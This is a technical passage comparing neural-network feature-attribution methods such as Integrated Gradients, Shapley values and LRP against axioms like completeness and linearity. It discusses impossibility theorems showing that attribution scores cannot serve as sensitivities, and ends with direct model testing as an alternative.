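Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features. With a zero baseline, the scores must be proportional to the features' values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (2, 1), IG meets this requirement by splitting the output of 27 into (18, 9), while Shapley values split it into (17, 10). It is hard to say why a neural network's features should be credited proportionally rather than by Shapley values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for investors who share a return, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

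The theorems also apply only where IG is defined. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the derivatives don't exist anywhere on the straight path. IG gives (1, 0) at (1, 0.999) and (0, 1) at (0.999, 1). A tiny change in the input moves all the credit from one feature to the other, so IG can violate continuity in a ReLU network. Noise can also distort the one method that satisfies all these axioms, which gives (11, −9) on the rippled function.

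### Do the axioms force a method to inherit gradient noise?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness, linearity and no credit for unused features tie every attribution to the gradient. Suppose that f is smooth, and choose any point x₀. A Taylor expansion splits f into a constant, a linear function whose weights are the derivatives at x₀, and a remainder. The constant uses no features, so all its scores are 0. By the argument used above for 3x₁ − x₂, each feature's score for the linear part is its weight times its distance from the baseline. Linearity then gives

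Rᵢ(f) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀) + Rᵢ(remainder)

If x₀ is the input and the baseline is zero, the first term is Input×Gradient.

To limit the second term, they add a condition. If two functions' outputs never differ by more than some amount, their attributions may differ by at most L times that amount. For d features with values between 0 and 1, the size of the second term is then at most

L · d · M / 2

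where M is the largest curvature of f. A linear function has no curvature, so the attribution is exactly the gradient times the distance. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that the known faults of Input×Gradient may carry over to every method that satisfies the axioms.

The theorem doesn't establish this for noise, and IG doesn't meet the added condition. The ripple 0.01·sin(1000·(x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds 0.01, but its IG scores are (10, −10). Raising the ripple's frequency without changing its height increases these scores without limit.

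Exact Shapley values meet the condition because they are averages of differences between outputs. On the rippled function they are about (1.01, 0.99), compared with (11, −9) for Input×Gradient. The theorem allows this gap because the function's curvature is 20,000, which makes the limit very large. A method can therefore satisfy all three axioms and still avoid noise, even where the gradient is noisiest.

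ReLU networks are piecewise linear, with corners where the pieces meet. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to smooth the corners slightly, apply the theorem and then reduce the smoothing. But as the smoothing decreases, the slope of the smoothed ReLU rises from 0 to 1 over a shorter and shorter distance, so M grows without limit and the bound becomes useless.

IG keeps much of the gradient's noise because it averages gradients along only one line. The axioms also allow methods that average more widely. IG is certain to keep the noise only in a network without biases, where IG with a zero baseline equals Input×Gradient.

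### Are the axioms useful or too restrictive?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* defends axioms as a way to make assumptions explicit. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), IG gives (½, ½) with baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0). Both are correct, because they answer different questions. When two methods disagree, the taxonomy argues, asking which heatmap is right usually means asking which axioms one prefers. Its main table checks more than 20 methods against nine axioms. These are some of the entries:

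| Method | Completeness | No credit for unused features | Implementation invariance | Symmetry | Linearity | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | conditional |
| IG | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | no | yes | yes | no | yes | conditional |
| Input×Gradient | conditional | yes | yes | no | yes | conditional |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | conditional | yes | yes | yes |
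| LRP | yes | conditional | conditional | no | yes | yes |

"Conditional" means the answer depends on details such as the architecture or the propagation rule. The table has no columns for the 2022 properties, and the taxonomy treats shattered and saturated gradients as ways for methods to fail.

Several entries need correcting. The gradient and Input×Gradient do satisfy symmetry as defined above, because two interchangeable features with equal values have equal derivatives. The maximum example shows that IG isn't continuous for every ReLU network. LRP's rules also have different properties but share a single row. In a ReLU network, the z rule is linear but can jump, while α1β0 isn't linear and jumps only at max-pooling layers. The networks f and g above show that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule isn't implementation invariant, although a second table in the taxonomy says it is.

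These errors are a point in favour of axioms, because a small example is enough to find and correct each one. No such example could settle whether SmoothGrad's heatmaps are too noisy.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau reply that completeness and the axiom about unused features are too restrictive. They keep linearity and require that nearly identical functions get nearly identical scores. They then choose scores for simple functions that equal 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside, and build every other function from these. In one version, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range.

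For the two-input network with inputs between 0 and 1, this choice gives scores of (2.5, 0.5) at (1, 1). The feature that lowered the output gets a positive score, and an unused feature would get the network's average output as its score. The discarded axioms had prevented such scores, though the framework also allows other choices.

### Can one method satisfy them all?

Exact Shapley values come closest to satisfying all the properties. With a single baseline, they satisfy completeness, affine scale invariance and, for any continuous network, all five axioms in the first table of this section. They depend only on the network's outputs, so adding a ripple of at most 0.01 to the output can change a score by at most 0.02, however steep the ripple is. Scores can have either sign, and a zero-valued feature can get a nonzero score if its baseline value isn't zero. On a reasonable reading, Shapley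 values also have all three properties of 2022.

The problem is that an exact calculation for d features needs the network's output for 2^d combinations of present and absent features. For the images of frames, with 4,225 pixels, that number has 1,272 digits. Dividing an image into 20 regions reduces the number to about a million, but the scores then can't distinguish pixels within a region. Approximations such as Deep SHAP are fast but lose some of the guarantees, including implementation invariance. Many of the combinations are also unnatural images, for which the network's output may mean little.

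No method can succeed if scores must also stay the same when the network is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different features from a correlated pair. A ranking faithful to each network must then change between them, and leaving the pair tied to avoid this makes the ranking incomplete. This fits the experiments of Krell and colleagues, in which correlated features made the heatmaps of separately trained networks differ.

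### What complete and linear methods can't tell a user

Even exact Shapley values can mislead someone who wants to know what happens if a feature changes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for every method that is complete and linear. They use a weak form of linearity, which requires that when the output is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

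They make two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and at least some of the baseline's values lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this for any behaviour made of straight lines.

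The idea of the proof fits in three functions of one feature, with baseline 0 and input 1:

a(x) = x

b(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

c(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

All three functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness each gives x a score of 1. But if x increases slightly from 1, the first output rises, the second falls and the third stays the same. The general construction works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any score, we can bend the function between that region and the baseline so that the change in output equals the score.

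Now suppose a user sees the score of 1 and has to decide whether the output is rising or falling. If the user answers "rising" with probability q, the answer is right with probability q for the first function and 1 − q for the second. More generally, for any rule that uses only the scores, let p₁ and p₂ be the guaranteed chances of recognising each of two behaviours. The theorem states that

p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1

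which is no better than tossing a coin. A positive score therefore doesn't show that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

IG and Shapley values satisfy both requirements in the theorem, so the taxonomy is wrong to describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem shows that a contribution can't be used as a sensitivity. It doesn't show that the IG and Shapley scores are wrong, because x contributed 1 relative to the baseline in all three functions. The gradient gives the correct sensitivity if the change is small enough. Composite LRP isn't linear, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but that isn't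 evidence that it would do better.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, and trained networks might behave better than functions constructed as counterexamples, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average behaviour. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a bell curve, they prove that for a certain range of baselines the score has the wrong sign for the local direction in 25 to 50 per cent of cases.

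They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10 per cent of their range. SHAP and IG were close to chance in nearly all the tests. On some of the tabular datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better. On images, no method clearly beat chance. However, the image tests concerned single pixels, whereas people mostly use heatmaps to find regions.

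The way out that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to decide on a concrete question first and then query the model directly. Suppose the question is whether changing one feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. Try n random values in that range and answer yes if the output changes noticeably. This test gives no false alarms, and if the feature does matter, the chance of noticing is at least

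1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations are enough for a 92 per cent chance.

The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, with the same values, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a chance of over 90 per cent takes about 20,000 evaluations. Direct testing is therefore practical for checking a specific suspicion, such as a hospital's stamp on an X-ray, but not for searching a whole image. A heatmap can still help to decide which features to test.
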